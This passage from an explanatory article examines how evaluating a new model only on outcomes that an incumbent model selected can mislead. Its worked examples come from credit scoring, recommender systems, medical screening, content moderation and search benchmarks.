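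Their study compared ordinary training with a form of reject inference that gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. They made the comparison ten times, with different cut-offs and ways of coding the variables. In nine of the ten, ordinary training did better both among accepted borrowers and among all applicants. In the other, which used the strictest cut-off, re-weighting scored higher than ordinary training among accepted borrowers (0.864 to 0.848) but lower among all applicants (0.709 to 0.737). But that test on accepted borrowers included only 70 bad loans, too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

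A larger reversal appears in the 2007 paper, again at the strictest cut-off. Banasik and Crook tried five methods, including re-weighting alone and re-weighting combined with a model that estimates approval and default together. On accepted borrowers, re-weighting alone scored 0.845 and the combination scored 0.732. On all applicants, the combination did better, with 0.750 against 0.736. The reversal would not have harmed a lender, because ordinary training beat both methods on both test sets.

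The log probably did much better here than at Kreditech partly because the candidates made different kinds of mistakes. In the British data, re-weighting usually made a model worse among both accepted borrowers and rejected applicants, so the harm was visible in the log. At Kreditech, labelling all rejects as bad made the model worse almost entirely among people the incumbent turned away. In the covariance formula, this means the loss difference was strongly related to the chance of approval at Kreditech, but only weakly related to it in most of the British comparisons.

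The two lenders also differ in whether AUC is too high or too low among accepted borrowers. At the strictest British cut-off, a model trained on accepted borrowers had an AUC of 0.865 when tested on other accepted borrowers and 0.782 on all applicants, the opposite of the pattern at Kreditech. Training only on accepted borrowers explains little of the drop, because a model trained on all applicants reached only 0.805. Most of the drop must occur because the top band of applicants is easier to sort than the rest. The artificial incumbent used several variables that the new models lacked, including the time since a County Court Judgment. In Cook's simulations, selecting on a separate source of information could raise a model's AUC, and that may have happened here. A lender with repayment records only for accepted borrowers therefore can't assume that its AUC is a cautious estimate.

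A lender usually wants to know whether to replace its current scorecard, but none of these candidates was the incumbent. Hand and Adams did compare an old scorecard with a new one, using a British bank's loans from 1994 to 1997. They built the old scorecard with 6 variables and the new one with 15, then tested both on about 22,000 other loans. Over all these loans, the old scorecard was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.676. When they kept only the 80% that the old scorecard rated best, the new one led by 0.661 to 0.633. The cut-off lowered the old scorecard's AUC by 0.048 and the new one's by only 0.015. They had shuffled the loans first, so changes over time could not have caused the reversal. A true gap of 0.005 hardly matters, but a bank that saw the new scorecard lead by 0.028 might well pay for new software and retrain its staff.

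### Retraining on one's own approvals

Lenders retrain their scorecards on the borrowers whom earlier scorecards approved, so the effects of selection can build up. This happened in the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues in which the bad rate among approved loans appeared to be 1.4% but was about 21%. The lender began with no repayment data and approved its first applicants on one strong feature, which stood in for a credit bureau score. Every batch of applicants came from the same distribution, so selection alone caused the gap.

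For one feature, no approved borrower had a value between −3 and 1, although the most common value among applicants lay in that range. The gap also widens because the bad rate is based on defaults among the 20% to 40% of cases that the scorecard rates safest. In a test set of approved borrowers, those cases come from a group that earlier scorecards had already rated as safe, whereas in production they come from all applicants.

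A scorecard trained on all applicants, which no real lender could build, had a bad rate about 6 points lower than the one trained on approvals. Selection therefore harmed the evaluation, which was off by nearly 20 points, far more than the scorecard. The gap remained about as large when Kozodoi and colleagues let a feature hidden from the scorecard override some of its decisions. On the microlender's real loans, however, estimates of the same bad rate from accepted borrowers were typically off by only 3.6 points. The simulation shows how bad the problem can get, but it is a poor guide to its usual size.

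*The Illusion of Improvement*, a 2026 study of reject inference, found that when a scorecard is retrained repeatedly, its accuracy can rise while its recall, the share of defaulters it catches, collapses. This can happen because accuracy depends heavily on how common defaults are. If only 5% of the people in a test set default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but catches no defaulters.

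Reject inference has had modest success even as a training method. Adrien Ehrhardt of the French bank Crédit Agricole and his colleagues tested several versions on simulated data and on the bank's consumer loans, and none was best in every test. The most successful version in the later paper by Kozodoi and colleagues, a refinement of shallow self-learning, raised AUC on the randomised sample from 0.798 to 0.817. They estimate that this would earn the lender up to 2.1 cents more per dollar lent. They also estimate that the lender would earn up to 5.7 cents more by using Bayesian evaluation to estimate the bad rate when deciding how many applicants to approve. This method fills in the missing outcomes at random according to each rejected applicant's estimated risk.

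## Recommendations, where users react only to what they were shown

A lender knows which outcomes it is missing, and it leaves rejected applicants out of its test set. Companies that recommend films, songs or products are missing far more outcomes, and the usual test counts each one as a dislike. For example, the film site MovieLens has released 32 million ratings from 200,948 users, but these cover only 0.18% of the possible user-film pairs. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero, 2026) calls counting the other pairs as dislikes the missing-as-negative assumption. It treats a film the user has never come across the same as one the user would dislike.

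### How clicks become a test set

Suppose a video site's incumbent model shows a visitor ten videos, and the visitor clicks on two. The site uses one click to train a challenger and hides the other. The challenger then ranks the rest of the catalogue for this visitor. Its nDCG is 1 if it ranks the video with the hidden click first, and 0.63 if it ranks that video second.

Suppose the visitor would also love a video that the incumbent did not show. A challenger that ranks this video first and the hidden click second has found two good videos, but it scores only 0.63, because the new video has no click and counts as a miss. A challenger that copies the incumbent's ranking is less likely to lose points this way, since every click in the log is on a video the incumbent chose. The test therefore rewards a challenger for resembling the incumbent as well as for predicting what the visitor likes.

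Popular items benefit in a similar way. Recommenders tend to show well-known items to many people, so those items collect many clicks, and a challenger that recommends them to everyone will find many of the clicks hidden for the test. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, call this a closed loop. In an open loop, the site would show items at random, and the incumbent would have no influence on the test. Picking test cases at random from the existing clicks does not open the loop. The sample can still be skewed towards popular items, as *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out.

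nDCG and recall count the recommended items that a user liked. Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation*, found that measures that count disliked items instead have the opposite bias and penalise popular items. This is probably because popular items have more recorded dislikes as well as more recorded likes.

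### A perfect recommender can lose to a list of hits

Suppose a user would enjoy 400 films that are not in the training data. The test set contains 20 of them, or 5%. A perfect recommender lists 50 films the user would enjoy, and on average 2.5 of these are in the test set. A list of the 50 best-known films includes only 30 that the user would enjoy. But people are more likely to have watched famous films, so perhaps 12% of those 30, or 3.6 films, are in the test set. The list of famous films therefore scores higher than the perfect recommender.

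In *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, Tian and Ekstrand (2020) used simulations to find out how often this would happen. They gave each simulated user a set of liked items, recorded only some of them as purchases, and hid a fifth of the purchases as a test set. They then compared an oracle, which recommended only items the user liked, with a recommender that offered everyone the most-purchased items. They tried two models of taste and two ways of recording purchases, and tuned each combination to each of three real datasets, for twelve versions in total.

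In nine of the twelve versions, the oracle won at least 86% of the runs on every measure. Tian and Ekstrand considered one of the other three the most realistic. It imitated purchases on the video-game store Steam, and popular games were more likely to appear in its records. The oracle won 85% of the runs there by nDCG but only 5% by recall and none by mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high the first hit comes in the list. In one version tuned to MovieLens, the popular list won every run on all four measures, but that version fitted the MovieLens data worse than any of the alternatives.

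Results from real users are milder. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) ran 22 recommenders for 51 keen MovieLens users. They used pooling, a method from search engine research in which people judge only the items that at least one system ranked high. The users made 31,236 judgements of films they had not rated on the site, including how interested they were in watching each film and what rating they expected to give it.

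Smucker and Chamani could then test the recommenders in two ways on the same 51 people. Under the ordinary method, which hides some of each user's old ratings, a recommender that listed the films with the most ratings came 11th of 22. Under the new judgements, it came 19th. The other recommenders moved by an average of 2.2 places, and the top four stayed in the same order. The old ratings therefore made the popularity-based recommender look better than it was, but anyone who used them to choose the best of the 22 would still have chosen correctly.

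It isn't obvious that a test should give popularity no credit. A film may well be popular because most people enjoy it, and Cañamares and Castells ask in *Should I Follow the Crowd?* whether popularity is a bias to avoid. The 51 users were also unusual in having rated an average of 1,425 films each, so they had probably already seen most of the famous films they would like. A list of hits might be more useful to a newcomer.

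Otero used a language model instead of human judges to assess films that each user had not rated, based on the user's past ratings and a summary of their tastes. Adding these judgements to the MovieLens test set weakened the correlation between recommenders' scores and the popularity of the items they recommended, with Kendall's tau falling by about 0.2. On Goodbooks, a dataset limited to 10,000 well-known books, the same method changed tau by less than 0.06 in either direction. The difference suggests that missing ratings for obscure items give recommenders that favour popular items their advantage, though the language model may also be biased towards famous titles.

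### Four films that changed a ranking

Jadidinejad and colleagues compared 104 recommendation models on logs from MovieLens, Netflix, Yahoo's music service and a simulated coat shop. They divided each test set into a small group of the most exposed items and a large group of the rest. Among the models they scored by nDCG on an older MovieLens dataset of a million ratings, Model A used Bayesian personalised ranking, which learns to rank items a user has interacted with above other items. Model B used weighted matrix factorisation, which describes users and items by short lists of numbers.

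| Test ratings | Number of ratings | Number of films | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200,018 | 3,449 | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| Less exposed films | 197,600 | 3,445 | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Most exposed films | 2,418 | 4 | 0.695 | 0.418 |

Model A won overall, although B won on 99% of the ratings. In similar examples from the other datasets, A's overall lead came from 18 films on Netflix, five songs on Yahoo or five coats.

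Averaging the two groups' scores, weighted by their numbers of ratings, would give about 0.343 for A and 0.351 for B, which would put B first. The overall scores differ from these averages because the way nDCG works gives the four films much more influence than their 1.2% share of the ratings.

First, nDCG is an average over users, not ratings, and the 2,418 ratings of the four films could come from as many as 2,418 of the roughly 6,000 users. Second, nDCG divides each user's score by the maximum possible, which grows more slowly than the number of films the user liked. The maximum is 1 for one film, 4.25 for nine and 4.54 for ten. If a user liked ten films in the test set and one of them was among the four, the score for that film has a weight of 1/4.54, or 22%, in the user's overall score, instead of 10%. The score for the other nine has a weight of 94%. The weights add up to more than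 100%, so an overall score can be higher than the weighted average of its parts, as it is for both models here.

Jadidinejad and colleagues describe the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Their textbook example is a study of kidney stones. One treatment worked better for both small and large stones but had a lower success rate overall, because doctors gave it to more of the patients with large stones. The MovieLens result is less paradoxical. Both models are tested on the same films and each does better in one group, so the overall winner depends on how much weight each group gets.

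### Whether winning on most of the ratings is enough

To correct the ranking, Jadidinejad and colleagues first estimate how often the incumbent exposed each item. Their data contain no record of what users saw, so they assume that exposure is proportional to

n^((γ + 1)/2)

where n is the number of recorded interactions with the item and γ is a constant fitted to each dataset. They split the items into groups, or strata, by this estimate, calculate nDCG in each group, and average the results:

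stratified score = Σ (share of test ratings in the group) × (nDCG in the group)

On MovieLens, this puts B ahead by 0.351 to 0.344, but it doesn't prove that B is the better model. B leads by 0.011 on the 3,445 films and A leads by 0.277 on the four, so B leads overall only if the four films have a weight below about 4%. The method gives them 1.2%, their share of the logged ratings, which depends partly on what the incumbent showed. Their weight would be 0.1% if the site counted every film equally, but they might deserve far more than 4% if it mostly recommends famous films.

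The method also differs from the correction that would have worked for the lender with two segments, which was to weight each segment by its share of all applicants. The stratified score keeps the proportions in the log but removes the extra weight that nDCG gives to a few very popular items. Within each group, a good film that the user never saw still counts as a miss.

Two of the datasets allow a better test because they include ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo's contains about 300,000 ordinary ratings of 1,000 songs by 15,400 users, 5,400 of whom also rated ten songs picked at random. In the Coat dataset, 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 picked at random, from a range of 300. Jadidinejad and colleagues trained all 104 models on the ordinary ratings, ranked them in several ways, and compared each ranking with the one based on the random items.

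| Ranking method | Tau with random items, Yahoo | Tau with random items, Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.622 | 0.202 |
| Stratified score | 0.710 | 0.283 |
| Less exposed items only | 0.722 | 0.509 |

The stratified score raised tau by 14% on Yahoo and 40% on Coat. The percentage increase on Coat is large because tau started so low, rising from 0.202 to 0.283. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 40% to 36% on Coat and from 19% to 14.5% on Yahoo. Weighting each rating individually by the inverse of its estimated exposure gave no significant improvement on either dataset.

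The gain also depends on how much of each list is scored. On Yahoo, it disappeared when nDCG covered only the top 10 or 20 songs, the ones a listener is likely to see. Ignoring the most exposed items worked well for full lists but badly for the top five songs on Yahoo, where it lowered tau from 0.599 to 0.407. In addition, 100 of the 104 models are only ten methods in ten sizes each, so the significance tests, which treat the models as separate evidence, probably overstate the certainty of the results.

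The example pairs from both datasets support the idea that B was better. On Yahoo, A led by 0.270 to 0.266 on the ordinary test set, but B led by 0.172 to 0.169 on random songs. On Coat, A led by 0.001 on the ordinary test set but trailed by 0.016 on random items. Jadidinejad and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

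It's also hard to say how much of this the incumbent causes. The exposure estimate is calculated from popularity, so it can't separate songs the incumbent promoted from songs people looked for because they liked them. In the Coat study, people chose the 24 coats themselves, which is at least part of why their ordinary ratings are unrepresentative. Changing a company's recommender would not remove that kind of selection.

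### Rankings from logs and from dense feedback

Showing users random items solves the problem of exposure but leaves few ratings per user. Even in Yahoo's random sample, each user rated only 1% of the songs. In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe a different approach, used by the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with many recorded views between them. Over 15 days, the app inserted the videos each user had not yet seen into that user's feed. The resulting data covers 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs. The missing 0.4% mostly involve videos by people the user had blocked.

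Parajuli and colleagues used this dataset and the judgements that Smucker and Chamani had collected to check ordinary test sets. They took 45 recommendation models. Some needed a minimum rating or watch time to count a training example as positive, and varying that minimum gave a total of 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They ranked the configurations by nDCG on an ordinary test set, then retrained them on all the ordinary data and ranked them on the dense feedback.

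They also varied the ordinary test. The model ranked either every item the user had not seen, 1,000 items drawn at random, or 1,000 drawn with a preference for popular ones. They scored only the top 10, 20 or 100 places and varied the threshold for counting an item as liked. The table gives the range of Kendall's tau across all these designs for two definitions of a good recommendation.

| What the dense test rewards | Lowest tau | Highest tau |
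|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: films of great interest in the top 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| MovieLens: films of great interest in the top 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| KuaiRec: videos watched at least twice over, in the top 10 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| KuaiRec: videos watched at least twice over, in the top 100 | −0.59 | −0.21 |

The best result, 0.43, came from ranking all unseen films and counting the top 100, but it still means that more than a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. No design was best for every purpose. Drawing 1,000 films with a preference for popular ones gave the highest agreement when the dense test was scored on the top 10, but some of the lowest when it was scored on the top 100.

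On KuaiRec, tau was negative under every design and for every definition of a good recommendation. A tau of −0.59 means that about four in five pairs of models are in the wrong order, so a company would have done better to reverse its ranking. The model that did best on the dense feedback ranked 35th of 123 under the design that Parajuli and colleagues label as the best-correlated, and no higher than 27th under any design. (The label is not quite accurate, since that design had a tau of −0.24 and another had −0.19.) On MovieLens, the best model on the dense feedback ranked 40th of 97 under the design that agreed most with that feedback, and no higher than 23rd under any design.

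Both winners were versions of BiasedSVD, which predicts the rating a user would give. On the ordinary KuaiRec test, the winner's nDCG rounded to 0.000. That test hid only five of each user's interactions, in a catalogue of more than 10,000 videos, and BiasedSVD's lists contained almost none of the hidden videos. To do well, a model had to predict which videos the user had watched and which of those the user had liked. On the dense test, it only had to predict which videos the user had liked, because the user had watched nearly all of them.

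Exposure could explain this difference. A model that learns from which items people interacted with also learns something about what the incumbent showed them, which gives it an advantage on an ordinary test set over a model that learns only from the ratings. The pattern is not universal. On MovieLens, three versions of fsSLIM, a method that learns from interactions, came third to fifth on the dense feedback and took the top three places on the ordinary test set.

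### How much of the disagreement comes from exposure

Parajuli and colleagues mention several other differences between the two tests, but did not separate their effects from that of exposure. KuaiRec has no ratings, so they treated the proportion of a video that each person watched as a rating. This may have put models that predict ratings at a disadvantage on the ordinary test and helped them on the dense test, which judged recommendations by the same proportion. But BiasedSVD also won on MovieLens, which has real ratings, so this does not seem to be the whole explanation.

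The two datasets were also split differently. On MovieLens, Parajuli and colleagues trained the models on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. The KuaiRec data are not in time order, so the team hid interactions at random, and a model could learn from views that came after the ones it had to predict.

The dense MovieLens judgements are also incomplete. They cover only films that at least one of the 22 original recommenders had ranked high, so if a model recommends a good film that all 22 overlooked, the recommendation still counts as a miss. Smucker and Chamani had also removed films with fewer than ten ratings, which reduced the catalogue from 87,585 films to 31,272. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that both steps favour popular films and may have made the two rankings look more alike than they are. If so, the true agreement on MovieLens is lower than 0.43.

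The way Gao and colleagues built KuaiRec may have lowered tau for a reason unrelated to exposure. To keep training and test data apart, they removed every interaction between the dense file's 1,411 users and 3,327 videos from the larger file, which Parajuli and colleagues used for the ordinary test. Those users make up a fifth of the 7,176 people in the larger file, and none of the 3,327 videos can count as a hit for them, even videos they enjoyed. A model that recommends these users the videos that the dense test rewards therefore gets no credit for those recommendations on the ordinary test. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the negative correlations, but it makes KuaiRec weak evidence that exposure alone can reverse a ranking.

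A separate experiment by Gao and colleagues isolates the effect of exposure much better. They kept between 10% and 90% of the dense data and deleted the rest, choosing what to keep either at random or with a preference for popular videos or for videos that many people liked. They tested eight recommenders that hold a simple conversation, in which the system asks about preferred topics or suggests videos until the user accepts one. The users, the videos and the reactions stayed the same, so any change in the recommenders' ranking had to come from the deletions.

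When each conversation had a single right answer, random deletion didn't change the ranking of the eight recommenders. When Gao and colleagues kept mostly popular videos, the recommender that always suggested popular videos looked better than it was. When they kept mostly well-liked videos, the one that always suggested well-liked videos looked better than it was, as did a more sophisticated system called EAR. The other recommenders mostly kept their places. So exposure alone can change a ranking, and it benefits models that resemble whatever decided the exposure.

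But when a conversation could have several right answers, which is more realistic, even random deletion changed the ranking of the systems. With few recorded likes, the simulated user said "no" too often to a system that asked about topics, because it accepted only topics that matched a recorded like. Biased deletion changed the ranking more. So part of the disagreement between an ordinary test set and a dense one can come from the number of missing reactions, and that part would remain even if the incumbent had shown items at random.

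Kuaishou also measured the exposure effect in ordinary use. At some requests, its app replaced one recommended video with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, and the company released the records as a dataset called KuaiRand. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared random and normal recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. People watched 34% of a video on average when the normal system had chosen it, and 13% when it was random. The order of the 38 video categories changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the ten most-watched categories the same. This is another case in which selection distorts scores more than their order, although the comparison covers categories rather than models, and a model that resembles the incumbent could gain more than any category does.

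Zhang and colleagues also divided the gap between the two sets of category averages into two parts. About 73% of it arose because people watched more of the same video when the normal system had chosen it, presumably because the system showed it to viewers who were likely to enjoy it. The other 27% arose because the normal system showed some videos more often than others. Each part accounted for about half of the differences between categories, which determine their order. The exposure estimate that Jadidinejad and colleagues use gives an item the same value for every user, so it can represent how often the normal system showed a video but not how well it chose the viewers.

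## Labels collected only for cases that an existing model picked out

A recommender's log lacks reactions that never happened. In abuse review, medical screening and search, the missing answer already exists. An unreviewed post either breaks the rules or doesn't, and a patient who never had a biopsy either has cancer or doesn't. But moderators and biopsies are expensive, so organisations mostly check the cases that an existing model picked out. (A payment that a fraud model blocks is a harder case, because blocking it also prevents the outcome.)

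Suppose a site publishes 100,000 posts in a day, and 200 of them break its rules. The incumbent flags 100 of these violations and 50 harmless posts. A challenger flags 140 violations and 50 harmless posts. Both models flag the same 80 violations and 20 harmless posts. Moderators review only the posts the incumbent flags, and the site counts every other post as harmless.

| | Incumbent | Challenger |
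|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 100% | 80% |
| Measured precision | 67% | 42% |
| True recall | 50% | 70% |
| True precision | 67% | 74% |

The challenger is better on both measures but scores worse on both when tested on the log. The site's records contain only the 100 violations that the incumbent found, so the incumbent's measured recall would be 100% no matter how many it missed. The 80 violations that both models found count as correct for the challenger, but the other 60 it found count as false alarms.

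Leaving out the unreviewed posts, instead of counting them as harmless, helps only partly. The test set then consists of the 150 posts that the incumbent flagged. On these posts, the challenger's precision is 80%, which is higher than its true precision, but its recall is still 80%, compared with 100% for the incumbent.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

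### Reviewing everything that either model flags

The site can rank the models correctly if moderators also review the 90 posts that only the challenger flagged. They will find 60 more violations and 30 more harmless posts, for a total of 160 known violations. The site still doesn't know the total number of violations, P, because neither model flagged the other 40. But the incumbent's recall is 100/P and the challenger's is 140/P, so the challenger's is 1.4 times as high whatever P is. Similarly, the ratio of their false-positive rates is 1 because each model flags 50 harmless posts. The site can now also calculate both models' precision exactly.

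The site should not use 160 as the total, because that would give the two models recalls of 62.5% and 87.5%, which are in the right ratio but both too high.

Posts that neither model flagged, like loan applicants whom both models reject, do not affect the difference in errors between the models. The challenger therefore misses 40 fewer violations and raises the same number of false alarms. If it had flagged 130 harmless posts instead of 50, it would have raised two extra false alarms for each extra violation caught, and the site would have to decide whether that was worthwhile. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, derive a confidence interval for this ratio in medical tests. They point out that the ratio applies only to the population sampled, because it depends on how common the disease is.

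Medical researchers use this design when they cannot justify a biopsy for everyone. They give each patient both tests, then send anyone who is positive on either for a definitive check. The PALMS study of cervical screening, *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, used this design with three tests and reported the ratios.

A less expensive version randomly assigns each person to one test and checks only the positives. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that with groups of equal size, the ratio of cases detected estimates the ratio of sensitivities (the medical term for recall), provided the disease is equally common in both groups. That condition can fail if people drop out. In a Dutch trial of cervical screening, more women withdrew from the group assigned to have a health worker take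 the sample than from the group who could take it themselves, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk. A site comparing two models avoids this problem because it can run both on every post.

### Why AUC can still come out wrong

Reviewing every post that either model flags is enough to compare the models at the thresholds used for flagging. But AUC depends on every threshold, including lower ones at which a model would flag posts that nobody reviewed, so comparing AUCs would require more labels.

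Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, calculated how collecting labels only for selected cases could mislead a screening trial. In their model, 1% of participants have a disease, and anyone who scores above a fixed threshold on either test gets a biopsy. The trial counts everyone else as healthy unless symptoms appear, which happens in 10% of cases. Of the people with the disease, 34% score above the threshold on Test 1 and 8% on Test 2. Test 2 has the higher true AUC, 0.70 against 0.64, but the trial would report 0.75 for Test 2 and 0.82 for Test 1.

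Among 10,000 participants, 100 have the disease and the trial discovers 45 of them. If each test's cut-off is set so that about 82% of healthy people test negative, Test 1 catches 34 of the 100 and Test 2 catches 43. Test 1's cut-off is just above the biopsy threshold, so the trial confirms all 34. Test 2's cut-off is far below the threshold, so many of the people it catches never have a biopsy, and the trial confirms only 23. The reported sensitivities are therefore 34/45, or 76%, for Test 1 and 23/45, or 51%, for Test 2.

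Of the simulated trials of 33,000 people, 71% found a significant difference between the tests, and all of these favoured the wrong one. Glueck and colleagues chose the parameters to produce a reversal, and they think many published trials reached the right conclusion. In a trial of digital and film mammography, for example, the two methods led to further tests for a similar share of cancer cases. A site comparing two models' AUCs should therefore be wary if one model sends far more posts to moderators than the other.

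### Finding what both models missed

The ratios show which model is better, but not whether either is good enough. If P is 200, the challenger catches 70% of violations, but if P is 1,400 it catches only 10%. The site can estimate P by having moderators review a random sample of the posts that neither model flagged.

The correction that Begg and Greenes proposed works in the same way. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies each group's cancer rate to the whole group:

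- Abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers
- Normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers
- Corrected sensitivity: 67/117 = 57%

The correction assumes that diagnoses are missing at random among patients with the same scan result, which random sampling ensures. In ordinary practice, a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan probably has another reason to suspect cancer. If so, the corrected sensitivity is too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three tests at once. But if nobody with negative results on every test has a biopsy, the method has no disease rate to apply to that group. A lender with a strict cut-off faces the same lack of overlap.

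### Why rare positives make the sample expensive

In the moderation example, the 99,760 posts that neither model flagged contain 40 violations, or about one in 2,500. A random sample of 1,000 of these posts has a 67% chance of containing none. The site could then be 95% confident only that the two models missed no more than about 300 violations, so the challenger's recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 88%. Even if moderators read a random sample of 10,000, more than 40 times as many posts as the two models flagged together, they would usually find between one and eight violations, and the resulting estimates of the challenger's recall would range from 58% to 82%.

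A single case can change the result substantially. If Cronin and Vickers' 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. They cite a real study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, in which a tenth had the disease and a tenth, mostly those with high scores, had the definitive check. The test's true AUC was 0.750, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of only 100 people, all of them checked, would have been about as precise. The correction was right on average, but the estimates varied widely because each study had few missed cases.

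The site can save effort by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below a threshold, as long as it corrects for the different sampling rates. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed violations are among the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts. Reviewing all 2,000 would find those 30. The other 10 would be spread over 97,760 posts that both models score as safe, and a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would have about a 90% chance of containing none of the 10 violations.

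Rarity is less of a problem for some other measures. Each model's false-positive rate is about 0.05% whether the models missed 40 violations or 300, because nearly all the other posts are harmless. *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests* (Samuelson and Abbey, 2016) shows that a rough estimate of a disease's prevalence is often enough to compare tests' specificities (the share of healthy people who test negative) or AUCs.

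Even measuring the ratio of recalls can require a large sample when positives are rare. The PALMS researchers expected 0.8% of women to have the target cervical abnormalities, and a quarter of women who needed follow-up to miss it. They calculated that they would need more than 25,500 women for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 80%.

### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

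Medical researchers can also find missed cases by waiting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model on past scans of 115,973 British women and followed their records for 39 months. The original screening had found 876 cancers. Another 336 appeared before the next screening, which found 789 more.

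The model's sensitivity was 91% when only the 876 cancers found at the time were counted. The human readers' final decision would score about 100% on those cancers, because a cancer could hardly be among the 876 unless the readers had recalled the woman for further tests. When all 2,001 cancers were counted, the model's sensitivity was 54%, higher than that of the readers' final decision and of the first reader alone (44%). A hospital that counted only the cancers its own readers had found would therefore have ranked the model below the readers on sensitivity.

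The longer count also has faults. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the first scan, so 54% is probably too low. The model marked the exact lesion in only a little over half of the later cancers it flagged, so it may have flagged some of them by chance. It also recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

### Search results that nobody judged

If the site keeps its 160 known violations as a permanent test set, a third model that finds some of the other 40 gets no credit for them. Search engine researchers face this problem with pooling, the method that Smucker and Chamani borrowed for films. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each team submits ranked lists of documents for a set of queries. Assessors judge the top documents, and researchers usually count the rest as irrelevant.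 This gives equal treatment to the systems that contributed to the pool, but it can penalise later ones.

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) reports that checks soon after TREC built its early collections supported using them to test later systems. *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) found that larger collections are more prone to bias. In a large collection, documents that repeat a query's words can be numerous enough to fill the pool of documents to be labeled. A later system that finds relevant documents with different wording is then at a disadvantage.

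One check is to judge a random sample of documents as well as a pool, as TREC did in 2006. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) reports that the two sets of judgements ranked the systems somewhat differently.

TREC's 2021 test of neural search systems had a more serious problem, because there were more relevant results than the organisers had the resources to judge. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) notes that NIST now discourages use of the collection. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives the organisers' rule of thumb that judging is complete enough for a query if no more than 40% of the judged results are relevant. A higher share suggests that many relevant results remain unjudged.

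### A leaderboard that changed order

MS MARCO, a widely used set of search tests, takes its queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For each query, Bing retrieved the top documents, software extracted ten passages from them, and an assessor picked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. The full collection has 8.8 million passages, but 94% of the queries in the public test set have only one labelled as correct. A system scores 1 on a query if it ranks a labelled passage first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, so it loses points for ranking an unlabelled passage higher even if that passage is a better answer.

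Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, asked crowd workers to compare the labelled passage with the top choice of a neural search system. Workers preferred the system's choice for 59% of the 5,112 queries where the two differed. For 500 queries, the researchers then had workers compare the top passages from leading systems with one another and with the labelled passage. They made the winner the new correct answer (keeping ties) and rescored 16 systems.

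Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.65, with most of the disagreement near the top. The system that had led on these queries fell to seventh, and the third-place system rose to first. An imaginary system that always put the original labelled passage first would have scored lower than 12 of the 16 real ones.

Bing's choice of passages is only one possible cause. The original assessors looked for a passage that contained an answer, while the crowd workers chose the better of two passages, so the two sets of labels also measure different things. The workers were also inconsistent: when the system and the label agreed on the best passage, a third of workers preferred the system's second choice.

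### What later measurements found

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, report a larger reversal. Rank1 is a family of models that reason in words about whether a passage answers a query. The team tested three Rank1 models against three older models on TREC's 2019 collection, then judged the passages in the top ten that had no label or that the original labels marked as wrong. The table gives nDCG multiplied by 100.

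| Model | nDCG, original | nDCG, new judgements | Top-ten passages originally unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA-13B | 77.2 | 76.9 | 3.9% |
| RankLLaMA-7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 3.9% |
| MonoT5-3B | 72.0 | 74.8 | 8.8% |
| Rank1-7B | 66.1 | 78.6 | 16.5% |
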